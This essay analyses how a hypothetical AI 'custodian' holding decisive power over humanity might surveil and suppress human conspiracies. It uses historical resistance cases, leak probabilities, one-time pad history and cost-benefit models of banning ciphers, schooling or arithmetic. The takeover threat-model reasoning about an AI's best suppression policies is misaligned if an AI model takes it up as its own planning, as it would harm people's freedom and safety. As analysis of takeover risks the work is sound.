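Both manhunts took years because the watchers had to find out whom to follow. A custodian with recordings of everybody would start from any suspicious note and trace it back through the recordings from its recipient to its writer. Passing the note through several people would make the tracing only slightly harder, and it would create more witnesses.

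### Tapping through a wall

Many of the American airmen whom North Vietnam held in Hanoi were in solitary confinement. The prisoners tried passing notes and whispering, but guards often caught them and punished them severely, according to PBS's *The Tap Code*. In June 1965, four prisoners who were briefly sharing a cell and expected to be separated agreed on a code they could knock on a wall.

One of them, Carlyle Harris, had picked it up by luck. He told The JAG Reporter (2020) that an instructor at a survival course had described prisoners in the Second World War tapping on a water pipe. Harris wondered how anyone could tap the dashes in Morse code, and after class the instructor drew him this grid:

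| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
| 2 | F | G | H | I | J |
| 3 | L | M | N | O | P |
| 4 | Q | R | S | T | U |
| 5 | V | W | X | Y | Z |

The sender taps the row number, pauses, then taps the column number, using C for K. DAWN is 1-4, 1-1, 5-2, 3-3, or twenty taps. The grid never changes and there is no key, so a guard who knew it could read everything he heard. The prisoners' privacy depended on there being too few guards to listen at every wall. A microphone in each cell would have ended that privacy, though the prisoners might still have tapped to keep each other company.

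The code let isolated men share news, pass on orders and encourage one another for years, but it did not get them out. In May 1969 John Dramesi and Edwin Atterberry climbed over the wall of another camp in Hanoi, but their captors caught them the next day and Atterberry died under torture. Harris spent 2,871 days as a prisoner (Hymel, 2025, *U.S. Air Force Vietnam POW Taught Fellow Prisoners to Communicate*) and went home in 1973 because the two governments had signed an agreement.

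### The arithmetic of trust

Prisoners in neighbouring cells could be fairly sure that they were on the same side. A group that recruits has no such assurance. If each recruit independently has a probability q of exposing the group, through treachery or carelessness, the chance that n recruits all keep it hidden is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

| Risk per recruit | 10 recruits | 100 recruits | 500 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
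| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |

East Germany gives a rough idea of a realistic figure. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that the Stasi had about 189,000 informers in 1989 in a country of 16 million. That is 1.2% of the population. Including full-time staff, about one person in 57 worked for the Stasi. Someone who recruited 100 East Germans at random would have had about a 30% chance of avoiding every informer.

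People recruit friends they trust, which lowers the risk of recruiting an informer, but the Stasi planted informers where it expected trouble. Ibrahim Böhme, a founder of East Germany's new Social Democratic Party in 1989, had informed for the Stasi for years. So had Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who defended dissidents and led another of the new parties.

The study reported by DW found that the informers acted mainly out of political conviction. A custodian could probably count on the same motive. If most people lived well and believed that a rival AI might kill everyone, many, including some of the plotters' friends, would report a plot without being threatened or rewarded.

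A much more cheerful estimate for conspirators comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes, who in 2016 published a model of how long large conspiracies could last. With n people who each have a probability p of leaking in a given year, he put the chance of exposure within t years at

1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year. Grimes estimated p from three scandals: the American internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee experiment, in which doctors left black men's syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic evidence from the FBI. His lowest value was about four in a million. At that rate, a faked Moon landing that involved 411,000 people would very probably have come out within four years, but 500 people would have a 99% chance of keeping a secret for five years. The table above, which assumes a 1%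 risk per person, gives them a 0.7% chance.

Grimes's estimate of p may be too high, because his sample includes only secrets that came out. He also counted the surveillance agency's whole staff, about 30,000 people, though far fewer can have known about the programme, and this makes p too low. When conspirators die off, his formula can wrongly make the chance that the secret is already out fall over time. More importantly for people under a custodian, his conspirators worked for the state or with its support, and no police force was looking for them. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but it is closer to the position of a hunted group.

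Groups can limit the damage by dividing into cells. If 100 people form 20 cells of five, each person knows only their own cell, and each has a 1% risk of being caught, about one cell is exposed on average. Splitting a secret among several members, as in Shamir's scheme, prevents one captured member from giving it away. But cells have to communicate to act together, and whoever carries their messages connects them. Vula was a small operation that most of the ANC knew nothing about, yet two arrests exposed much of it.

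### Knowing that others will act

A small group can plan sabotage without many recruits, but a mass protest or strike needs thousands of people, most of whom will join only if they expect thousands of others to do so. Each person must know the date, and must also know that the others know it and are counting on them. People have common knowledge of something when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

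Secret messages between pairs are a poor way to make people certain of what others will do. Suppose Alice and Bob will each act at dawn only if certain that the other will, and the custodian may block any message. Alice sends DAWN. She can't be certain that it arrived, so Bob confirms. He can't be certain that his confirmation arrived, so Alice confirms that she received it, but that message could be blocked too.

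No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose a plan worked with some smallest number of delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, and so must be willing to act even if it was lost. Because the two must act together, the other person would then have to act without having received it. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

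Real people settle for good odds instead of certainty, so two friends with a fairly reliable channel can coordinate. This gets harder as the group grows. For each of 100 people to promise each of the others to take part, they must send 9,900 messages, and nobody would know which of the other promises had arrived. A single announcement in a crowded square avoids this problem, because everybody who hears it can see the others listening. But the custodian hears it too, so a cipher doesn't help.

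Four men organised the California prison hunger strike of 2013 from the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, where staff operated the cell doors by push button and watched through cameras. Prisoners there talked through their doors, the vents and cracks in the corners of the exercise cages (The Marshall Project, 2026). Officials had unintentionally helped the organisers in 2006 by moving the men they considered gang leaders into a single corridor to cut them off from their followers. Leaders of rival gangs became allies there, according to Prison Legal News' *California Prisoners Unite in Hunger Strike to Protest SHU*.

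The organisers announced the strike publicly months in advance, and supporters outside spread the news. Even so, one prisoner recalled in the Prison Journalism Project that "It was all rumors, until the day arrived." Nearly 29,000 people (30,000 according to the Zinn Education Project) in two-thirds of the state's prisons and four private ones then refused food. A few days later, the prison department, which counted only people who had missed nine meals in a row, put the number at about 12,400. The same four men had led two smaller strikes in 2011, which won no reforms but showed prisoners that others would join.

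The authorities knew the date of the hunger strike but could not stop prisoners from refusing meals. The strike needed no tools, no meeting place and very little secrecy. It lasted almost 60 days, and in 2015 a legal settlement ended indefinite isolation in California's prisons. But by 2018 all four organisers were back in long-term isolation, according to Perilous Chronicle's *California Prison Hunger Strike*.

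### A revolt that surprises the rebels

Informers can report a plan only if somebody has made one. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. Everyone, including these hidden opponents, then overestimates the government's support. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can lead a few more people to speak out, which encourages others.

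In a hypothetical group of ten people, everyone would like the government to go. The first will protest even if nobody else does. The second and third will each join once two people are protesting, the fourth once there are three, the fifth once there are four, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first person therefore protests alone, and the country seems calm. If the second person then has a bad day and becomes willing to join a single protester, that makes two, which brings in the third person, and soon all ten are in the street. None of them could have predicted this, because none knew how many protesters the others were waiting for.

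Events in East Germany closely fitted Kuran's paper a few months after it appeared. The Stasi knew the organised opposition well, and in June 1989 it counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members. At the end of August its chief, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like that of 1953 was about to break out, and one assured him that it was not. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. Stasi officers had reported growing discontent, but they did not foresee how quickly it would lead to mass protests.

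The marchers did not need secret messages, because peace prayers took place at the same Leipzig church every Monday and anyone who wanted to protest knew where and when to find others. Two activists filmed the October march from a church tower, and West German television, which most East Germans could watch, showed the footage the next day. People elsewhere learned that the crowd was huge and that the police had not fired, and they knew that their neighbours had learned it too.

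A custodian would have better information than the Stasi. If it could judge each person's private feelings, it would know that all ten people in the example wanted change. To predict a protest, it would still need to know their limits precisely, since an error of one in the second person's limit changes the forecast from one protester to ten. But it could also watch for the first few protesters and quietly send them home, or keep others from hearing about them.

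### Watchers who do not tire

Several of these groups lasted as long as they did because their opponents were human. Vula and Provenzano had help from inside the police, the Hanoi guards could not listen at every wall, and American intelligence needed years to learn one courier's name. An AI watcher cannot be bribed with money, and its attention does not lapse. It could also compare the records of a whole population in the time a detective takes to read one file. How long these groups survived is therefore a poor guide to how long a group could survive under a custodian.

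The ways they failed are a better guide, because saved messages, a followed package and a colleague who talks would all be at least as useful to an AI as to a police force. The record is biased because it leaves out groups that were never discovered, unless their members later told the story. Some secret groups must have done better than these, but most of them also faced human watchers, so adding them would not show that people could hide from an AI.

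A trick that fools one police officer may not fool the next, which gives human police forces one advantage over a custodian that uses many copies of the same AI. The copies may all share a blind spot, and a group that found it could use it anywhere. But the group would struggle to tell that it had found one, because a custodian that noticed the trick could let it continue in order to see who else used it.

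Mass refusal would also have less effect on a custodian. East Germany's rulers needed soldiers who would shoot and workers who would turn up, but a custodian could use machines for both. A hunger strike would put pressure on it only if it cared whether people lived, and even then it could force-feed the strikers. In August 2013 a federal judge allowed California to force-feed hunger-striking prisoners who were close to death, including some who had signed requests not to be revived.

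The groups that achieved most also had help from places their watchers did not control. Vula had its flat in London, the airmen had a government negotiating for their return, the hunger strikers had lawyers and reporters, and the Leipzig marchers had West German television. If a custodian held all decisive power, its subjects could not get help from anywhere outside its control.

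## What the custodian would have to suppress

Suppose Alice and four friends want to wreck the power station that supplies the custodian's nearest computers. Alice has made a 250-letter one-time pad for each friend and handed it over in person. She sends each friend an order and each replies, which makes eight messages. Making and handing over the pads takes eight secret acts, and writing and reading the messages takes another 16, for a total of 24 before anyone goes near the power station.

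The custodian's options range from leaving the group's secrets alone to abolishing arithmetic lessons. The table lists six policies from mildest to harshest and applies each one separately to Alice's group.

| Policy | Steps it breaks | What happens to the five | When a custodian with milder policies might still want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard only weapons and computers | Act | They agree on dawn in secret, and machines stop them at the fence | (Mildest policy) |
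| Watch people write and read | Make a key, write, read | A camera reads the order on Alice's desk | It doesn't know everything that needs guarding |
| Allow only readable or reworded messages | Send | The post rejects Alice's ciphertext, so they meet and talk | It can't see into homes |
| End private meetings | Share the key, trust | They can use the pads they have but can't make new ones | It can't listen to conversations |
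| Ban teaching about ciphers | Make a key, write | Nothing changes, because they already know how | It can't watch people and expects to rule for generations |
| Remove arithmetic or literacy | Write, read | They match coloured beads, or they talk | Hardly ever |

### Guarding what people could use

A custodian that guards the power station well doesn't need to know that Alice has a plan. People would keep their private letters, their conversations and every school subject, but would lose explosives, some laboratory equipment and any computer the custodian didn't control.

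Forethought's essay on lock-in comes close to recommending this policy for an institution run by loyal AIs. According to Forethought, such an institution would have to control access to military power and stop people from leaving its territory, because emigrants could build a rival civilisation in space. Emigration would no longer matter once the institution held all reachable space. The institution might also have to control some ideas, though Forethought thinks this is unlikely. Forethought calls these conclusions more speculative than its case that total surveillance is possible.

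Such an institution could keep copies of everything important all over the world, so sabotage would seldom threaten it. If the custodian had 1,000 computing sites and each of the five destroyed one, it would lose half a percent of them. Forethought's main doubt is about hacking. When one institution runs everything, the same software flaw might exist everywhere, and five people who found it could do more damage than they could with bombs.

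The policy is sufficient only if the custodian knows what to guard. In the discussion under Cotra's post, the objector worried about a genius who finds an unexpected material for running a computation. Pencil and paper would be too slow. Training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations. If all 8 billion people did one sum a minute, eight hours a day, they would need about 700,000 years. A method a thousand times more efficient would still take about 700 years. A custodian that controls the computers therefore has little to fear from people who merely understand the mathematics of AI.

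### Watching desks and ending private meetings

If the custodian isn't sure what needs guarding, it can learn from the plotters. Alice's order may name a target or material the custodian had overlooked, and the custodian can read the order through a camera above her desk before she enciphers it.

If the custodian checked one act in ten at random, the five would get through their 24 acts unnoticed about 8% of the time. If it checked one in a hundred, they would succeed 79% of the time. Even if it watched constantly, the custodian could miss a message that Alice enciphered in her head with a key she had memorised.

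Suppressing hand ciphers would end people's privacy at home, including the privacy of diaries and unfinished thoughts. Hidden cameras that nobody knew about would spare people the feeling of being watched, but they wouldn't deter anyone either.

The custodian could restrict the supply of keys by ending private meetings. Alice and a friend use eight letters of their pad when she sends DAWN and gets a four-letter reply, so each pad lasts for 31 such exchanges before they need a new one. People who share no secret cannot agree on one while an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power hears everything, except by a few methods that would be hard to use under a custodian. One-time pads would therefore disappear as people used up their old keys, even if every library still had books explaining the method.

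Isolating people would not stop Alice's group in time if they already had their pads and only needed one message each. It would also be a terrible way to live, because nobody could be alone with a spouse, a child or a doctor. A custodian that could hide a microphone at every meeting would get nearly all the security without keeping people apart, so it would have reason to isolate them only if it couldn't listen. Isolation is also hard to enforce. American prisoners in Hanoi, for example, communicated by tapping through the walls.

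### Forbidding messages that nobody else can read

A custodian could refuse to deliver anything it couldn't read and reword everything else to remove hidden messages. Alice's ciphertext would never arrive, but she could replace her eight messages with four short conversations. The policy stops her only if the custodian also controls meetings. A custodian that watches her desk gains little from rejecting her messages, because it knows what she wrote. Rejecting ciphertext makes most sense for a custodian that runs the post but can't see into homes.

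Besides blocking secret messages, the rewording would mean that readers could never be sure which words in a love letter, joke or poem were the writer's own.

Governments have often banned secret writing on particular channels. The *State Treaty between Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony of 25 July 1850*, published in the General Imperial Journal of Laws and Government, joined the four states' telegraph networks. It let governments send telegrams in code but required everyone else to write in uncoded German. Telegraph offices had to refuse private messages that broke the law or seemed harmful to public morality, and they kept the originals for at least two years. Telegraph staff had to swear to keep messages private. The treaty didn't cover the post, so a merchant could still mail a message in cipher.

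Fifteen years later, twenty states accepted private telegrams in cipher as long as the countries at both ends allowed them (ITU, *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)*). Telegrams in ordinary language could not contain unusual word combinations or abbreviations, which made it harder to pass off a code as plain text.

Amateur radio has kept a stricter rule. International regulations once required amateurs in different countries to communicate in plain language and to limit themselves to technical tests and personal remarks too unimportant for the public network (Federal Register, 2006). In 2003 a conference replaced the plain-language rule with a ban on encoding messages "for the purpose of obscuring their meaning", except for signals that control satellites. American law has a similar ban (FindLaw). US regulations also let officials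 order an operator who uses an unlisted digital code to stop using it or to keep records that can be converted back into readable text (eCFR).

Many of the people under this ban support it. ARRL, the American association for amateur radio, opposes encryption on amateur frequencies even for limited use in emergencies. *Prohibited communications*, an older rule for personal radios in the American Code of Federal Regulations, went further and banned "messages with hidden meanings", except for "10 codes" such as 10-4 for "message received".

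Export controls have treated machines and software more strictly than ideas. The United States classed most encryption software as a munition until 1996. In 1994 the State Department let people export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed computer code, but not a disk of the same code. The government relaxed its rules considerably in 2000. The remaining controls apply to encryption that uses digital techniques, so they don't cover a paper pad.

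Other encryption laws put pressure on companies and suspects. A British law from 2000 lets the authorities order someone to hand over the key to electronic data. Refusal can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse. Somebody who has burned a pad page has no key to hand over, though they may have to convince a court of that. An Australian law from 2018 lets agencies require companies to build new ways of helping investigators, as long as these don't create a weakness that affects everyone. China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, requires special systems for state secrets but lets citizens protect their own information with commercial encryption.

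None of these laws forbids knowing how a cipher works. Governments have found it easier to control a telegraph office, a radio frequency or a company than what somebody does with a pencil. A custodian could enforce a general ban on ciphertext much better than any government, but it would still have to notice someone enciphering by hand, and by then it could read the plaintext.

### How often people have invented the pad

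Banning lessons about ciphers would not stop Alice from using one she already knows, but it might leave her great-grandchildren without the idea of a one-time pad unless one of them reinvented it.

Frank Miller, a banker in Sacramento, thought of the one-time pad in 1882. His telegraph codebook assigned numbers to about 14,000 words, phrases and blank entries. Steven Bellovin, in *Frank Miller*, quotes his instructions for keeping the telegrams secret. A banker should write a list of irregular "shift-numbers", send a copy to the other bank and add the next number on the list to each code number. If the total exceeded 14,000, the banker should subtract 14,000, so a word numbered 13,800 with a shift of 483 became 283. The banker should erase each shift-number after use and never use it again.

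The shift-numbers in Miller's examples all had three digits. If a banker had used only three-digit numbers, a watcher could have narrowed each word down to 900 of the 14,000 entries. The method would have had perfect secrecy if the shift-numbers had been drawn evenly from the whole range. Miller also used the list to authenticate telegrams. The sender used the next shift-number to choose one of 100 "test words", and the receiver checked it against the same list.

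Bellovin at first doubted that anyone had used the system, partly because senders had no easy way to indicate which shift-number a message started from. *Further Information on Miller's 1882 One-Time Pad* (2016) presents documents suggesting that people used it more than historians had supposed and that Miller understood the danger well.

Around 1917 Gilbert Vernam, an engineer at AT&T, built a machine that combined a message on paper tape with a key on another tape. Bellovin concludes in *Vernam, Mauborgne, and Friedman* that Vernam probably had the idea of never repeating the key. Joseph Mauborgne, an army officer who later claimed that idea for himself, may instead have suggested making the key random.

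They did not fully understand what they had. Mauborgne thought long tapes were impractical because a million characters needed a reel more than two metres across. The army's test network used two loops of 999 and 1,000 characters, which together produced 999,000 key characters before repeating. As late as 1920, Mauborgne seems to have thought the two loops were as secure as a true one-time tape, although the codebreaker William Friedman had already found ways to attack them.

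In the early 1920s, the German codebreakers Werner Kunze, Rudolf Schauffler and Erich Langlotz were reading French messages that added a short, repeating key to code numbers. They realised that they couldn't have read the messages if the French had used a random key digit for every code digit, and by 1923 the German Foreign Office was using paper pads of random digits, according to Dirk Rijmenants's website *Cipher Machines and Cryptology*. According to Tiltman's *The GEE System-I*, the office bought its first machine for printing pads in 1925. The machine-made key eventually allowed American codebreakers to read the office's messages.

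These cases may not be fully independent. Bellovin found that Miller and Parker Hitt, a friend of Mauborgne's, both attended a military ball in 1907. Hitt later wrote that the key for one cipher should be as long as the message. Bellovin thinks Miller probably mentioned his book, but there is no record of what they talked about.

The inventors also knew far more than people who had never heard of secret writing. Miller knew about telegraph codes, Mauborgne was an army codebreaker, and the Germans were professional codebreakers. Even with such knowledge, the last step could take decades. A codebook from 1845 had already suggested adding several secret numbers in an agreed order, 37 years before Miller told bankers to make the numbers irregular and use each one once. The history is good evidence that a custodian couldn't suppress the pad while leaving other ciphers alone, but weaker evidence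 that the pad would soon return if people had forgotten every kind of cipher.

To make people forget, the custodian would have to remove textbooks and a lot of history and fiction, then wait for everyone who remembered to die. Removing only the theory wouldn't work, because people used the pad for decades before Shannon proved it secure, and AT&T built a one-time tape without anyone there fully understanding its advantage.

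The custodian might do better to leave books on ciphers in the library. Many beginners would choose a short, memorable key or use a page of key twice, so the custodian could read their messages. A ban would deprive it of those messages, and the most careful plotters would learn from it that ciphers were worth rediscovering.

### Taking away arithmetic and writing

A worried reader of Shannon's proof might conclude that a custodian would have to abolish mathematics. But the pad needs very little of it. Adding letters by hand takes sums no larger than 25 + 25, and people who can't add can use a printed table. Alice could even manage without letters or numbers by using two strings of beads:

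| | 1st bead | 2nd bead | 3rd bead | 4th bead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | White | Black | Black | White |
| Key | Black | Black | White | White |
| Sent: white if the two match, black if they differ | Black | White | Black | White |

Alice's friend has a copy of the key string and compares it with the beads that arrive, using the same rule. The first bead on each string is black, so the message starts with white. The second beads differ, so the message continues with black. Four beads can stand for any of 16 instructions that the pair have agreed on, such as "meet at dawn". To make the key, Alice draws a bead from a bag with equal numbers of white and black beads, threads another of the same colour onto the key string, puts the drawn bead back and shakes the bag before drawing again.

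A one-time pad made of beads has perfect secrecy for the same reason as the version with letters. To use it, a person only has to tell whether two beads are the same colour and keep the beads in order. If arithmetic and writing were banned, people could therefore still use the pad, but they would struggle to share out food, give change, measure medicine or keep a calendar.

People who can't read can also organise without ciphers. In August 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began a revolt that destroyed hundreds of plantations within weeks. Most of them could not read or write, and their leaders had planned the revolt at secret meetings. To prevent such a revolt, a custodian that had abolished schools would still have to watch meetings or guard the plantations. If it could do either well, it would gain almost nothing by abolishing schools.

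Advanced mathematics is different because it could help people design weapons or a rival AI. But the custodian would have reason to restrict only particular subjects, and would need to do so only if it couldn't control the laboratories and computers people would need to build what they designed.

### Whether ideas would need policing

Human dictators police ideas because they depend on soldiers and officials who could change their minds. Forethought argues that an institution served by reliably loyal AIs would have little or no reason to police ideas, since the rest of the population could not threaten it by thinking differently. The institution could even let people vote to change some policies without risking a revolution.

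The essay allows two exceptions. An institution's AIs might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments, so the institution would have to keep those arguments from spreading. That would give it more reason to close philosophy departments than to restrict arithmetic. Or the institution might rely on a less capable AI because its goals were more stable. It would then have to stop anyone from developing a more capable one, which might mean restricting computer science research. In either case, the only reason to ban pencil-and-paper ciphers would be to stop people from using them to share the suppressed arguments or research.

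China offers some evidence about what a government restricts when it can read most of what people write. For a 2013 study, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked which ones had disappeared. The censors were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of the government than praise. They removed posts connected with protests or other gatherings far more often, whether the posts supported the government or opposed it. They even removed posts about a rush to buy salt, which people wrongly hoped would protect them from radiation after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

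In 2014 the same researchers reported finding the same pattern in an experiment in which they submitted their own posts to 100 sites. Two other political scientists, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky, later objected that the 2013 data included many complaints the government had invited during public consultations. When they allowed for this, they found that censors also targeted criticism.

If King and his colleagues are right, even a government that needs its people's cooperation can tolerate a lot of hostile opinion as long as it can break up gatherings. A custodian needs less cooperation, so it should have less reason to care what people think. It might welcome complaints, because it could use them to find out who was unhappy. The posts that China's censors removed were public and readable. To prevent a mass protest, a custodian would have to suppress public announcements, which a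 ban on ciphers doesn't affect.

Suppose instead that the custodian is weak or thinly spread, and can guard only 200 of its 1,000 sites. Alice can pick one of the other 800, so the custodian has to find her before she acts. Checking every letter for ciphertext might take far fewer machines than guarding those sites, and the rule against unreadable messages would then be worth having, as would a ban on gatherings.

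A ban on teaching would still help little, because it would take effect too slowly. A custodian is most likely to be weak in its first years, when billions of people remember what a cipher is. By the time the last of them died, the custodian would have had most of a century to build more guards. The ban would matter only to a custodian that stayed weak for generations, and such a custodian would have trouble enforcing it.

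### What an AI would lose by closing schools

An AI that gained from human work would have a selfish reason to keep people educated. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that cares nothing for people but wants what they produce, in his example zinc. If it takes everything, people lose their reason to produce more. He compares the AI to a secure autocrat, who gains more by taxing subjects for years than by robbing them once.

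Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s the smaller amount it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year if it takes only a share. The discount factor δ measures its patience: something worth 1 next year is worth δ today. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI should tax whenever δ is at least two-thirds. With δ at 0.95, taxing is worth 800, compared with 290 for taking everything. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He adds that even an AI that enslaved people would provide healthcare, food and education if these increased what it could extract over the long run.

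His model can be extended to a ban on arithmetic. Suppose people who couldn't add produced so much less that the yearly tax fell from 40 to 15. The value of taxing them would drop from 800 to 300, so the ban would cost the AI 500. If the AI valued its continued control at a million, it should impose the ban only if that cut the chance of losing control by more than one in 2,000. Guards and cameras would very probably reduce the risk by that much for less than 500.

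Slaveholders in the American South faced a similar choice and restricted some education. In 1830 North Carolina's legislature made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, arguing that this tended to cause rebellion. The law's title added "the use of figures excepted". Enslaved people who could count were useful to their owners, and the legislators apparently saw little danger in it. Out of self-interest, they therefore allowed arithmetic but not literacy, whereas someone worried about one-time pads might recommend nearly the opposite.

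Thompson's argument is also weaker for a self-sufficient custodian. He argues that people might still have a comparative advantage, meaning that the AI would give up more by doing simple work itself than by leaving it to people. That holds only while the AI's time and machines are scarce. If the AI could build a robot that mined zinc using fewer resources than a miner needs to live, it would gain nothing from the miner or the miner's schooling. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to reduce harmful side effects such as pollution, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing from them. Schools would then depend on whatever concern for human welfare had led the custodian to keep people alive.

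Extreme caution could outweigh such a regard and any profit from human work. If the AI in the example valued its control at a trillion instead of a million, a ban that lowered the risk by one in two billion would be worthwhile. But an AI that would abolish arithmetic for such a small gain would probably also take steps that lowered the risk more, such as isolating everyone or, as Soares expects, killing them. Abolishing arithmetic makes sense only within a narrow range of caution, and only after the custodian has exhausted its better options.

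A ban on knowledge, like any policy, becomes harder to maintain over very long spans of time. If each person had a one-in-a-billion lifetime chance of inventing the pad, a population of 8 billion would produce about eight inventors per generation, and hundreds of thousands over a million years. The custodian would have to find each of them before they taught anyone else, which would mean watching what people wrote and said to one another. A custodian that could do that would also see Alice's order to her friends.
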